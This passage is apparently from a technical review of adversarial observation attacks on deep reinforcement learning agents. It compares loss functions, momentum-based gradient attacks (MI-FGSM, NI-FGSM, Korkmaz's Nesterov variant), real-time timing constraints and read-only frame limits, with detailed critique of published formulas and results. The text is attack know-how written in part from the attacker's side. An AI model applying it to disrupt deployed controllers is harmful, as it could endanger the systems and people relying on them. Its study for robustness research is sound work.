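| 2000, 1900, 1700 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |

The gradient has almost vanished in the third row. The gradients of the individual Q-values are a hundred times larger than in the first row, but the probabilities that multiply them are several thousand times smaller.

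As the attack closes the gap between the first two actions, the weight on the second action rises from 0.00005 towards 0.5. L1 normalisation keeps this growth from making later gradients outweigh the early ones in MI-FGSM's accumulator, as it does for a classifier.

Normalisation doesn't restore the balance between the alternatives. The second and third actions have similar influence on the direction of the perturbation in the first row, but only the second action has any in the third row. Dividing by a norm doesn't remove this difference in direction.

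Normalisation also can't recover gradient terms that have been rounded to zero. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most neural network software uses, the preferred action's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the runner-up trails by about 17. The software then gives $\nabla_x Q_{a^*}$ a weight of zero, so the attack still raises the runner-up's value but no longer lowers the preferred action's. At a gap of around 100, the remaining weight also rounds to zero, and normalising the gradient means dividing zero by zero.

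The simplest remedy is to divide the Q-values by a temperature before the softmax, so that the gaps between them are typically around 1. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the Q-values unchanged. That was probably adequate for Atari, where Mnih and colleagues had clipped every reward to −1, 0 or 1 during training. An attacker facing an agent trained on raw scores or physical costs should check the gaps first.

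An alternative is to skip the softmax. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, used the margin between the best alternative and the preferred action in a training method for DQN:

$$J(x, a^*) = \max_{a \neq a^*} Q_a(x) - Q_{a^*}(x)$$

Multiplying all the Q-values by a constant multiplies this gradient by the same constant, so L1 normalisation removes the effect of scale. However, the loss includes only one alternative action at a time, so the attack's target can change between iterations when the runner-up changes. Momentum then averages gradients that push towards different actions.

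### Aiming at the worst action

Lowering the probability of the best action doesn't necessarily raise the probability of a bad one. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, built their loss around this objection. They define the worst action $a_w$ as the one with the lowest Q-value on the clean observation, and the attacker minimises

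$$J_w(x) = -\log p_{a_w}(x)$$

This is a targeted attack in which the agent's Q-values determine the target, so the targeted version of MI-FGSM applies directly. It also avoids the flattening, because the gradient of this loss is large when the target's probability is small, as it is at the start of the attack. With Q-values of 200, 190 and 170, the gradient's weight is close to 1, compared with 0.00005 for the untargeted loss. The gradient fades only after the third action has become dominant, when the attack has already succeeded.

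However, an attack with a tight budget might be able to switch the agent to its second choice but not to its last choice, which is the target. The loss also assumes that the Q-values are close to correct, a condition that Pattanaik and colleagues state. The Q-values are probably least accurate for the actions the attack targets, because a trained agent seldom takes them and so gets little data about them.

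Their algorithm computes one gradient, then tries several random step lengths along it. For each candidate, it finds the action the agent would take, looks up that action's Q-value at the true observation, and keeps the candidate with the lowest value. On two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, this lowered the return more than Huang and colleagues' attack did. The two attacks differ in both the loss and the checking step. Random noise with the same check also beat Huang and colleagues' attack, and it beat a version that followed the gradient for several steps without checking, so the check may matter as much as the loss. A momentum attack can add a similar check with little extra computation by keeping the most damaging iterate instead of the last one, since each iteration already runs the network on the previous result.

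### Losses for continuous actions

A robot controller has no list of actions to rank. Pattanaik and colleagues attacked deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy network outputs a single action *π(x)* and whose critic network estimates the Q-value of any action. They followed the critic's gradient downhill, and that gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_x Q(x, \pi(x)) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}$$

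The term $\partial Q/\partial x$ measures how the critic's estimate changes with the observation when the action is held fixed. An attacker who follows it finds observations that lower the critic's estimate, which is of no use because the true situation hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues corrected this by always evaluating the critic at the clean observation $x$ and using the perturbed observation $\hat x$ only to choose the action, so that the attacker minimises $Q(x, \pi(\hat x))$. They found the corrected form more successful.

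PPO has no such critic. Its value network estimates the return from a situation, without reference to an action, so minimising its output has the same fault with no correction available. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a loss that needs only the policy, the Maximal Action Difference (MAD) attack. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the agent's clean and perturbed action distributions. For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu(x)$ and a covariance Σ that doesn't depend on the observation, this becomes

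$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mu(x) - \mu(\hat x))^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\mu(x) - \mu(\hat x))$$

Dividing by the covariance makes errors count more in joints where the policy is precise. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the divergence for a joint with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.02 for a joint with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The MAD divergence is zero at the clean observation, its minimum, so its gradient there is zero too. MI-FGSM started from that point would divide zero by zero in its first iteration and never move. The attacker has to start from a random point, as PGD does, or add noise. Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) gives this method as an algorithm with early stopping, which ends the search when neither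 the perturbed observation nor the value of the resulting action is changing much.

Close to the clean observation, the gradient of the divergence is proportional to the current perturbation, so the first gradients are small and depend heavily on the random starting point. L1 normalisation gives them as much weight in the accumulator as the later, more informative gradients. A decay factor below 1 may therefore suit this loss better than the value of 1 that works for image classifiers.

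MAD finds the largest change in the action, which isn't always the most harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on PPO agents for three simulated robots, with budgets on normalised joint readings. The last column shows their other proposal, Robust Sarsa, in which the attacker watches the agent, trains a separate Q-function for it, and uses that function to compute the attack. Each return is averaged over 50 episodes.

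| Robot and budget | No attack | Random noise | PPO's value network | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 1505 | 779 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4620 | 4480 | 4589 | 4469 | 914 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5271 | 5648 | 5495 | 1140 | 1036 |

On Walker2d, the MAD attack did no better than random noise, but the Robust Sarsa attack cut the same agent's return by four-fifths under the same perturbation budget. Changing the loss made far more difference there than a better optimizer is likely to make.

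### Which frames can the attacker change?

The attacks of Huang and colleagues compute a gradient over all four frames in an Atari agent's stack. The agent may already have stored the three older frames, so the attacker has to rewrite the agent's memory to apply the full perturbation.

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can change what the agent has stored. They proposed a read-only setting, where the attacker can alter only what the agent perceives. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, adopt the same restriction. They argue that an attacker who can write to the agent's memory does not need adversarial perturbations, because it could destroy the agent's performance by overwriting that memory.

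A read-only attacker can still run MI-FGSM, but only on the newest frame, which has 7,056 numbers. At every iteration, it sets the gradient for the three older frames to zero. It should do this before computing the L1 norm, because otherwise an iteration whose gradient is mostly on the older frames would add little to the accumulator. If the four frames influence the output equally, the linear estimate of the damage falls to a quarter of what it would be for an attack on all four.

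Earlier perturbations may recover some of this. In many agents the stack slides forward by one frame per decision, so an altered frame stays in the stack for four decisions. The older frames are therefore perturbed too, but the attacker computed those perturbations for earlier choices. In the set-up Tekgul and colleagues describe, the agent builds a new stack only at every fourth frame. Three of the frames are already in memory before the observation is complete, so an attack that needs the complete observation comes too late to change them.

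Newer agents often have no frame stack. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack DreamerV3, which receives a single 64 × 64 colour image and keeps its history in a recurrent internal state. Their attacker can change the current image but not that state, so the read-only restriction is part of the agent's design. They argue that the recurrent state also dilutes isolated perturbations, and that an attack has to perturb the images in a consistent direction over many steps to have much effect.

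### How many iterations fit between two frames?

Tekgul and colleagues set a stricter limit than the 67 milliseconds between an Atari agent's decisions. They use the interval between two frames, because the attacker has to alter each frame as it arrives. From this interval of about 17 milliseconds they subtract the time the agent itself needs to respond. They then timed several attacks on a Quadro P5000 graphics card:

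| Agent | Time available | FGSM | Sequential attack | Universal perturbation | FGSM steps that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 5,300 ms | 0.027 ms | 12 |
| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 7,020 ms | 0.027 ms | 7 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 20 ms | 0.029 ms | 25 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 20 ms | 0.024 ms | 22 |

The last column is calculated by dividing the time available by the FGSM time. One iteration of MI-FGSM takes about as long as one FGSM step, so the usual ten iterations would just fit within the limit for the DQN agent but exceed it for the PPO agent playing Pong. An attacker who only had to finish before the next decision could run about 50 iterations against the DQN agent.

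A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes before the game and adds to every observation. Computing it for the DQN agent took 36 to 138 seconds. The sequential attack in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) averages gradients over the first few observations of an episode and adds the resulting perturbation to all the later ones. Xiao and colleagues list this attack as fast enough for real time, while Tekgul and colleagues list it as too slow, apparently because they time different steps. Adding a finished perturbation takes almost no time, but computing it mid-episode took more than five seconds in Pong, during which the attacker has to pause the game or let it run unattacked.

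Tekgul and colleagues also dismiss iterative attacks in general as unrealistic, arguing that they must query the agent repeatedly and reset the environment. That objection applies to attacks that test candidate perturbations on the victim. A white-box attacker can run every iteration on its own copy of the network, where the only constraint is computing time.

More recent attacks do search at every step. Wang and colleagues allow eight gradient steps per frame and require the perturbation to be ready before the next environment step. To speed up the search, they collect 600 perturbations in advance, extract the 32 directions that best summarise them, and adjust only 32 coefficients during the episode. They report that this cuts the time per frame roughly tenfold compared with searching all 12,288 pixel values. They attribute the speedup to the smaller number of variables, but their method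 still computes a gradient for every pixel before projecting it onto the 32 directions, so the source of the speedup isn't obvious. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also searches at every step, but its attacker has no access to the victim and evaluates all its candidates on its own surrogate policy.

### Resetting or carrying the accumulator

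A classifier sees unrelated images, so an attack on one begins each image with an empty accumulator. An agent sees a sequence, and the attacker has a choice. It can reset the accumulator at every environment step, or start step *t* + 1 with what was left from step *t*:

$$g_0^{(t+1)} = \lambda\, g_T^{(t)}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Setting λ to 0 resets the accumulator at each new observation. This assumes nothing about how similar successive observations are, but it leaves the first iterations without past gradients to stabilize them. On image classifiers, running a few preliminary iterations to fill the accumulator improved transfer. Carrying the accumulator over from the previous observation would provide the same head start without the extra iterations.

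Carrying momentum from one observation to the next assumes that their gradients are similar. Successive screens in Pong are nearly identical, but their gradients may not be. If the gradient is concentrated around the ball, it moves when the ball does. A change in the agent's preferred action is worse for the attack. Suppose the agent preferred to move up, and the attack accumulated momentum away from up and towards down. If the ball bounces and the agent now rightly prefers down, the carried momentum pushes it towards the correct action.

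How long this lasts depends on the decay factor. Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient was +*c* in all ten iterations of one step and is −*c* throughout the next. With μ = 1 and λ = 1, the accumulator starts the second step at 10*c* and loses *c* per iteration, so it never turns negative and the pixel never moves in the right direction during that step. With μ = 0.5, the accumulator starts at about 2*c* and the pixel turns around almost immediately.

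Indirect evidence suggests that useful perturbation directions persist across environment steps. The sequential attack of Xiao and colleagues in effect accumulates gradients over these steps, then keeps the result fixed. Tekgul and colleagues found that this attack, like the others they tested, reduced the return to its minimum at a budget of 0.01 in every Atari setting except a PPO agent playing Freeway. FGSM, which computes a new gradient each time, was still the most effective at smaller budgets, and the sequential attack was erratic on some agents. Tekgul and colleagues also tested a precomputed version of the sequential attack on ImageNet, where successive images are unrelated. It fooled the classifier on at most 30% of images, compared with a published 78% for a universal perturbation. The two methods also differ in ways other than their use of sequence, so this result only suggests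 that averaging over time relies on the observations being similar.

The results of Wang and colleagues suggest a limit to this persistence. On a simulated walking robot, their 32 precomputed directions cut the return by 26.1%, compared with 12.6% for a search over all pixels and 6.9% for 32 random directions, so perturbations from earlier observations were clearly partly reusable. A single fixed pattern cut the robot's return by nearly as much (23.3%), but on Pong it cut the return by only 14.3%, compared with 85.7% for their adaptive attack. Each figure is an average over only five episodes.

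The attack carries information from one step to the next in two ways. It starts each search from the previous step's coefficients, and it averages the new result with the old one, which gets a weight of 0.75. Removing the averaging raised the damage slightly, from 26.1% to 26.8%, and made the perturbation change nearly three times as much from frame to frame. So the averaging made the attack smoother, which may help it avoid notice, but no stronger. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because the search can still begin from the previous solution when the averaging is off.

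Wang and colleagues warn against doing the same averaging directly on pixels, because it could move the perturbation away from effective directions. If a pixel's perturbation was +24 grey levels and its best new value is −24, the weighted average is +12, which has the wrong sign. They didn't test this, and opposite coefficients would also cancel in their 32 directions. An accumulator carried between steps suffers less from this problem than an averaged perturbation, because new gradients can reverse it before the agent acts if the attacker has enough iterations left. An attacker who carries it would do well to choose a small λ and reset the accumulator whenever the agent's preferred action changes.

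## What does the Nesterov look-ahead add, and how was it brought to agents?

At every iteration, MI-FGSM measures the gradient at the attack's current point and adds it to an accumulated total. The total from earlier iterations already determines part of the next move. In 1983, Yurii Nesterov published a general optimisation method that instead measures the gradient at the point where this accumulated total alone would lead. Jiadong Lin and colleagues used the idea in NI-FGSM, a sign attack on image classifiers, in 2020. *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain* (Korkmaz, 2020) proposed a version for agents the same year.

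### Measuring the gradient one move ahead

Polyak's momentum keeps a velocity *v* and moves by it. For an attacker who wants to increase a loss *J*, the updates are

$$v_{k+1} = \mu\, v_k + \alpha\,\nabla J(x_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + v_{k+1}$$

The term $\mu v_k$ doesn't depend on the new gradient, so the search will move by at least that much before any correction. Nesterov's change is to measure the gradient after this part of the move instead of before it:

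$$v_{k+1} = \mu\, v_k + \alpha\,\nabla J(x_k + \mu\, v_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + v_{k+1}$$

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let $J(x) = -x^2/2$, which has its maximum at 0 and gradient $-x$. The search is at $x = -1$ with a velocity of 1.5, $\mu = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Method | Where it measures the gradient | Gradient | New velocity | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak's momentum | −1 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
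| Nesterov's momentum | 0.35 | −0.35 | 1.175 | 0.175 |

At −1 the slope still points right, so Polyak's method accelerates and overshoots the maximum by 0.85. Nesterov's method instead measures the slope at 0.35, where the existing velocity alone would carry the search. That point is past the maximum, so the slope there points left and the method slows down, overshooting by only 0.175.

To first order, the look-ahead adds one term to the gradient:

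$$\nabla J(x_k + \mu v_k) \approx \nabla J(x_k) + \mu\, H v_k$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so $Hv_k$ measures how the gradient changes along the direction of travel. In the example, *H* is −1 and the correction is −1.35, which turns the gradient of 1 into −0.35. If the loss is linear in that direction, the correction is zero and the two methods take the same step.

Networks like those used in these experiments are made largely of units that output either zero or their input, so their outputs are linear within small regions of the input space. The gradient of the attacker's loss changes only when the input crosses into another region or the softmax probabilities shift. A look-ahead too short to cause either change returns nearly the same gradient as before.

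Nesterov proved that on smooth convex problems, the error of his method after *k* iterations falls in proportion to 1/*k*², compared with 1/*k* for plain gradient descent. The proof requires each step to move by the velocity. A sign attack instead moves every pixel by the same amount, its loss isn't convex, and it usually stops after about ten iterations. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over, and experiments are needed to show whether the look-ahead helps an attack.

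### The three lines of NI-FGSM

NI-FGSM starts like MI-FGSM, with an empty accumulator $g_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = x$. Each iteration then has three lines:

$$x_k^{\mathrm{nes}} = x_k + \alpha\,\mu\, g_k$$

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k^{\mathrm{nes}}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k^{\mathrm{nes}}, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{ x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1}) \right\}$$

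The first line computes a temporary point that the attacker uses only to measure a gradient. The other two lines are those of MI-FGSM with the gradient taken at that point. Each iteration still needs one forward and one backward pass, so the look-ahead adds only one addition. Because the accumulator starts empty, the temporary point in the first iteration is the clean image, and the attack can't differ from MI-FGSM until the second iteration.

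The temporary point differs slightly from where momentum alone would take the attack. In Nesterov's method the search moves by its velocity, so if the new gradient were zero it would end up at $x_k + \mu v_k$. NI-FGSM moves by the sign of the accumulator, so a zero gradient would take it to $x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)$, with every pixel shifted by the full α. The printed look-ahead instead shifts each pixel in proportion to its accumulated gradient, so a pixel with a small total hardly moves in the look-ahead but moves by α in the actual step.

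### Does it transfer better than MI-FGSM?

Lin and colleagues tested NI-FGSM on ImageNet with the settings Dong and colleagues used for MI-FGSM, a limit of 16 grey levels and steps of 1.6 levels. They computed perturbations on Inception-v3 with between 4 and 16 iterations, and NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at the same number of iterations. The two attacks differ only in the look-ahead, so this comparison isolates its effect. The advantage would matter most to an attacker short of time, such as one who has to fit 7 to 12 iterations between two frames of an Atari game, but it was measured for transfer between classifiers.

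They also report that NI-FGSM perturbations from Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 on 52.6% of images, against 20.7% for I-FGSM. This larger gap comes from momentum and the look-ahead together, but mostly from momentum. On the same pair of networks, Dong and colleagues had already raised the rate from 22.8% to 48.8% by adding momentum alone. Yin and colleagues measured 54.3% for MI-FGSM on that pair, higher than the NI-FGSM figure. The three experiments did not share images or code, so these numbers can't rank the two attacks. They suggest the look-ahead adds a few points at most, about as much as results for the same attack vary between papers.

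The strongest attacks in the NI-FGSM paper use the look-ahead and also average the gradient over copies of the image with scaled-down pixel values, so their success rates are weak evidence of how much the look-ahead adds by itself.

### How far ahead does the formula look?

The look-ahead shifts pixel *i* by $\alpha\mu g_i$, and the size of $g_i$ depends on how the attacker normalises the gradient. The L1 norm makes the absolute entries of each gradient add up to 1. An Inception-v3 image has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 entries, so the average entry of a normalised gradient is 1/268,203, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. With α = 1.6 and μ = 1, the average shift is

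$$1.6 \times 1 \times 3.7 \times 10^{-6} \approx 6 \times 10^{-6} \text{ grey levels}$$

for each gradient in the accumulator. If nine successive gradients agreed perfectly, the shift in the tenth iteration would still be only about 0.00005 levels. The step that follows is 1.6 levels.

With pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, the average shift is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the 6 × 10⁻⁸ gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0.5 to 1. Adding the average shift to a pixel in this brighter half of the range therefore leaves the pixel unchanged.

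The problem doesn't show up in the two-pixel example used earlier for MI-FGSM. The first normalised gradient there was (0.6, 0.4) and the step was 2/255, so the look-ahead would shift the pixels by 1.2/255 and 0.8/255, a reasonable fraction of the step. L1 normalisation makes the absolute values of all the entries sum to 1, which is harmless with two entries but makes the average look-ahead shift tiny with a quarter of a million.

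Dividing by the mean of the absolute values instead of their sum makes the average absolute entry 1 and the average look-ahead 1.6 levels per accumulated gradient.

| Normalisation | Average entry of one normalised gradient | Average look-ahead with one gradient accumulated | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values (L1, as printed) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.000006 levels | 1.6 levels |
| Mean of absolute values | 1 | 1.6 levels | 1.6 levels |

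The choice of scale makes no difference in MI-FGSM because the sign step discards it. In NI-FGSM, the scale affects the look-ahead before the sign step, so two programs that produce identical MI-FGSM attacks can produce quite different NI-FGSM attacks.

With the printed normalisation, NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM would measure their gradients at practically the same point and have practically the same success rates. That is hard to reconcile with NI-FGSM's consistent advantage at 4 to 16 iterations. Judging by these results, Lin and colleagues probably divided by the mean, or by something of similar size, in their experiments. Anyone reimplementing the attack should choose the normalisation deliberately, because copying the printed formula effectively removes the look-ahead.

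Dividing by the mean causes a different problem, because the look-ahead then grows as gradients accumulate. If successive gradients agreed, the average shift would reach 14.4 levels by the tenth iteration. A pixel that had already moved 14.4 levels by then would be 28.8 levels from its original value in the look-ahead, well outside the limit of 16. If the gradients were unrelated, their total would grow roughly with the square root of their number, and the average shift would be about 5 levels. In either case, pixels with large gradients would shift by several times the average.

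Late in the attack, NI-FGSM may therefore measure gradients at images that the attacker could never submit. This need not hurt transfer, because a gradient measured off the path depends less on the details of the surrogate's loss around one point. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, accumulating gradients from random nearby points also improved transfer. If NI-FGSM works for the same reason, its benefit comes from sampling a wider area and has little to do with Nesterov's braking.

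### Korkmaz's rule for agents

Korkmaz presented the attack on 18 July 2020 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The workshop's site lists only the title and the author, and ICML's page for the paper links to a recorded talk but has no abstract. The full text does not seem to be publicly available.

The update rule survives because Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, printed it among the background formulas. Two later works repeat it unchanged: *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) and *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024). With *s* for the observation and *a* for the action, it reads

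$$v_{t+1} = \mu\, v_t + \frac{\nabla_{s_{adv}} J(s_{adv}^t + \mu\, v_t,\, a)}{\|\nabla_{s_{adv}} J(s_{adv}^t + \mu\, v_t,\, a)\|_1}$$

$$s_{adv}^{t+1} = s_{adv}^t + \alpha\,\frac{v_{t+1}}{\|v_{t+1}\|_2}$$

The accumulator *v* plays the part of *g* in NI-FGSM. Line by line, the two attacks compare as follows.

| Part of the update | NI-FGSM | Korkmaz's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker measures the gradient | $x_k + \alpha\mu g_k$ | $s_{adv}^t + \mu v_t$ |
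| How gradients accumulate | Old total times μ, plus the new gradient divided by its L1 norm | The same |
| How the observation moves | Every pixel by α, according to its sign | A step of total length α along *v* |
| How the attack stays within its budget | Clipping each pixel | No clipping in the printed rule; *T* steps of length ε/*T* cannot exceed ε in L2 |

The rule is the L2 version of MI-FGSM except for the point at which the gradient is measured, so how far a pixel moves depends on how the gradient is distributed. If the gradient is spread evenly over all 28,224 numbers of an Atari observation, each pixel moves by α/168, since 168 is the square root of 28,224. If the same gradient is spread over only 1% of the pixels, perhaps those around a ball and a paddle, each of these moves by α/16.8, ten times as far, and the rest don't move.

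### What size is the look-ahead on an Atari observation?

NI-FGSM multiplies its look-ahead by α, so the look-ahead scales with the step size and has the same units as the image. Korkmaz's rule omits α from the look-ahead. The entries of *v* have no units, so the size of the shift in grey levels depends on how the agent's software stores pixels. A shift of 0.00004 is about 0.01 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, but 0.00004 levels if they run from 0 to 255.

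For an 84 × 84 × 4 observation, the entries of an L1-normalised gradient have an average magnitude of 1/28,224, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Korkmaz's 2024 paper on diagnosing agents uses ε = 0.001 and a decay factor of 0.1, so the average look-ahead is a tenth of that, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, this is 0.0009 grey levels. The look-ahead barely grows as the attack continues, because at this decay factor the accumulator cannot exceed 1.11 times the size of a single normalised gradient.

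How this compares with the step depends on what ε limits. Huang and colleagues scaled their L2 budget so that ε = 0.001 meant a total length of 0.168, but ε could also be the total length itself. The table assumes ten steps of equal length, a gradient spread evenly over the pixels, and pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Meaning of ε = 0.001 | Length of one step | Change per pixel in one step | Look-ahead per pixel | Look-ahead relative to the step |
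|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled as by Huang and colleagues, total length 0.168 | 0.0168 | 0.026 levels | 0.0009 levels | 1/28 |
| Total length 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 levels | 0.0009 levels | 6 |

The look-ahead is either a small correction or several times longer than the step it is supposed to anticipate. Concentrating the gradient on 1% of the pixels makes the look-ahead ten times longer without changing the length of the step, so the look-ahead becomes about one third or 60 times as long as the step. The same formula can therefore behave very differently from one observation to the next, depending only on how many pixels influence the agent.

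Replacing the L1 norm with the mean fixes the look-ahead in NI-FGSM, but here it would break this rule. The average entry of *v* would be 1 and the look-ahead 0.1, which on a 0-to-1 scale is 25 grey levels and a hundred times ε. A look-ahead of $\alpha v_t/\|v_t\|_2$, the move that the accumulated direction would produce by itself, would have the same length as the attack's own step for any budget, image size or pixel scale.

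### How much momentum is left at a decay factor of 0.1?

On image classifiers, attacks transferred best with a decay factor μ of about 1.0. A μ of 0.1 gives the newest gradient 90% of the total weight, the one before it 9%, and all earlier ones together 1%.

When the gradient at a pixel changes sign, the accumulator then keeps its old sign only if the old gradient was more than ten times larger than the new one. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel's accumulator after two iterations would be 0.04 − 0.3 = −0.26, so the pixel would reverse direction, as it does without momentum. The attack is in most respects an ordinary iterated attack with L2 steps.

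The choice of 0.1 may still be informative, because Korkmaz writes that the settings follow earlier studies and are optimised to reduce the agent's reward as much as possible. If an earlier search settled on 0.1, heavy momentum didn't help against those agents. That would fit the results on classifiers, where the only measured gain from momentum was in transfer. The 2024 paper doesn't show the search, so readers can't tell whether it included larger values or how much worse they were.

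### Which loss does the attack increase?

According to Korkmaz's survey, *J* is "based on the cost function used to train the policy". For a DQN agent that cost is the squared gap between the network's estimate and a target *y*, which consists of the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Its gradient with respect to the observation is

$$\nabla_s\,(y - Q(s,a))^2 = -2\,(y - Q(s,a))\,\nabla_s Q(s,a)$$

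Following this gradient lowers the value of the preferred action, as an attacker would want, only when *Q* is below the target. When *Q* is above it, the gradient raises that value and makes the agent more certain of its choice. The attacker also cannot compute the target *y* in time, because the reward and the next situation arrive only after the agent has acted.

The phrase "based on" could include the more practical cross-entropy loss that Huang and colleagues used. Korkmaz uses that loss for a different purpose in the 2024 diagnostic paper, so the attack probably uses it too. The training loss would work especially poorly for a momentum attack, because the sign of the error can differ from one observation to the next, and the accumulator would then add up gradients that cancel.

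### Does *t* count iterations or environment steps?

Published descriptions of the attack disagree about how it uses momentum. Schott and colleagues list it as NM-FGM, describe it as "keeping momentum in the perturbations over time steps", and say it requires one forward and one backward pass. By this account, the attacker computes one gradient per observation, and *v* carries information from earlier time steps.

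Korkmaz's 2021 paper introduces the formula as "a momentum-based extension of the iterative fast gradient sign method", which suggests repeated updates to one observation. Several details of the formula point the same way:

- The new perturbed observation is the old perturbed observation plus a step, and no new frame from the game enters the rule.
- The action *a* has no index, as one would expect if it is a label that stays fixed while the attack iterates. The same paper writes $s_t$ and $a_t$ when it means moments of the game.
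- The step length is α, the symbol that the I-FGSM formula just above it uses for one small step among many.

The notation isn't conclusive, because the I-FGSM formula uses *N* to count iterations, while the momentum formula uses *t*, which usually denotes environment steps.

Taken literally, the formula can't run over environment steps. After 15 steps, about one second of Atari play, the agent would still be looking at the first frame of the attack with 15 layers of perturbation on top. A version that works over time has to add the perturbation to the current clean observation:

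$$v_{t+1} = \mu\, v_t + \frac{\nabla_s J(s_t + \mu\, v_t,\, a_t)}{\|\nabla_s J(s_t + \mu\, v_t,\, a_t)\|_1}, \qquad s_t^{adv} = s_t + \varepsilon\,\frac{v_{t+1}}{\|v_{t+1}\|_2}$$

This is a reconstruction that neither Korkmaz nor Schott and colleagues print. It would explain why Schott and colleagues give the attack's compute as one pass per observation. If *t* counted iterations, the accumulator would be empty when the attacker used it in that single pass, and the attack would reduce to a single gradient step.

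The two readings lead to different attacks:

| | *t* counts iterations | *t* counts environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients per observation | Several, perhaps ten | One |
| What *v* contains | Earlier gradients for the same observation | Gradients for earlier observations |
| What the look-ahead anticipates | The next update of the perturbation | Nothing, unless the next observation needs a similar perturbation |
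| Time on the Pong DQN agent that Tekgul and colleagues measured | About 13 ms for ten iterations | About 1.3 ms |

With a decay factor μ of 0.1, carrying the accumulator over environment steps does little to help or hurt the attack. The previous observation contributes 9% of the total weight and the one before it less than 1%, so past directions fade almost at once. With μ near 1, there is a serious risk that the accumulated direction persists after the agent's preferred action changes, but at 0.1 this risk is very small.

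The index in the printed formula seems more likely to count iterations, given the formula's wording and its fixed action. Schott and colleagues may still be right about the workshop paper if they saw a version that explained the index. Anyone testing "the Korkmaz attack" has to choose one of the two readings and say which. The recorded talk or the original code might settle the question.

### What did the experiments on agents measure?

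Neither Korkmaz's 2021 paper nor the two 2024 works report an agent's return or the attack success rate under this attack. The experiments in the 2021 paper make agents take their second-best action and measure the drop in score, without perturbing any observation. None of the three works gives the workshop paper's games, baselines or numbers.

The 2024 diagnostic paper did run the attack, with settings that come from a study of detection by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen. The agents were trained on four Atari games with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate Q-values. Korkmaz wanted to know which pixels the agent's decisions are most sensitive to, and whether attacks change them. For each observation $s_i$ in a set *S*, collected over ten episodes, the method computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at that observation, $g_i$, and combines the gradients into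 a matrix:

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^\top$$

The eigenvector of this matrix with the largest eigenvalue, $\mathcal{G}_S$, is the single pattern of pixels that best lines up with all the gradients. A pattern *z* captures an amount $q(z) = z^\top \mathcal{L}(S)\, z$ of the agent's sensitivity in *S*. Korkmaz compares the pattern from another set of observations, *S′*, with the original one by dividing the two amounts:

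$$\Lambda = \frac{q(\mathcal{G}_{S'})}{q(\mathcal{G}_S)}$$

This quotient lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.34 means the pattern from the attacked episodes captures 34% as much of the agent's sensitivity in ordinary play as the best pattern does. The table compares the Nesterov attack with three attacks that search for a small perturbation to change the agent's decision. The column for ordinary play comes from a separate set of unattacked episodes and shows how much the quotient drops by chance.

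| Game | Ordinary play | Nesterov | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.992 | 0.787 | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.726 |
| BankHeist | 0.836 | 0.341 | 0.284 | 0.175 | 0.309 |
| RoadRunner | 0.765 | 0.383 | 0.162 | 0.535 | 0.525 |
| Pong | 0.493 | 0.344 | 0.041 | 0.328 | 0.105 |

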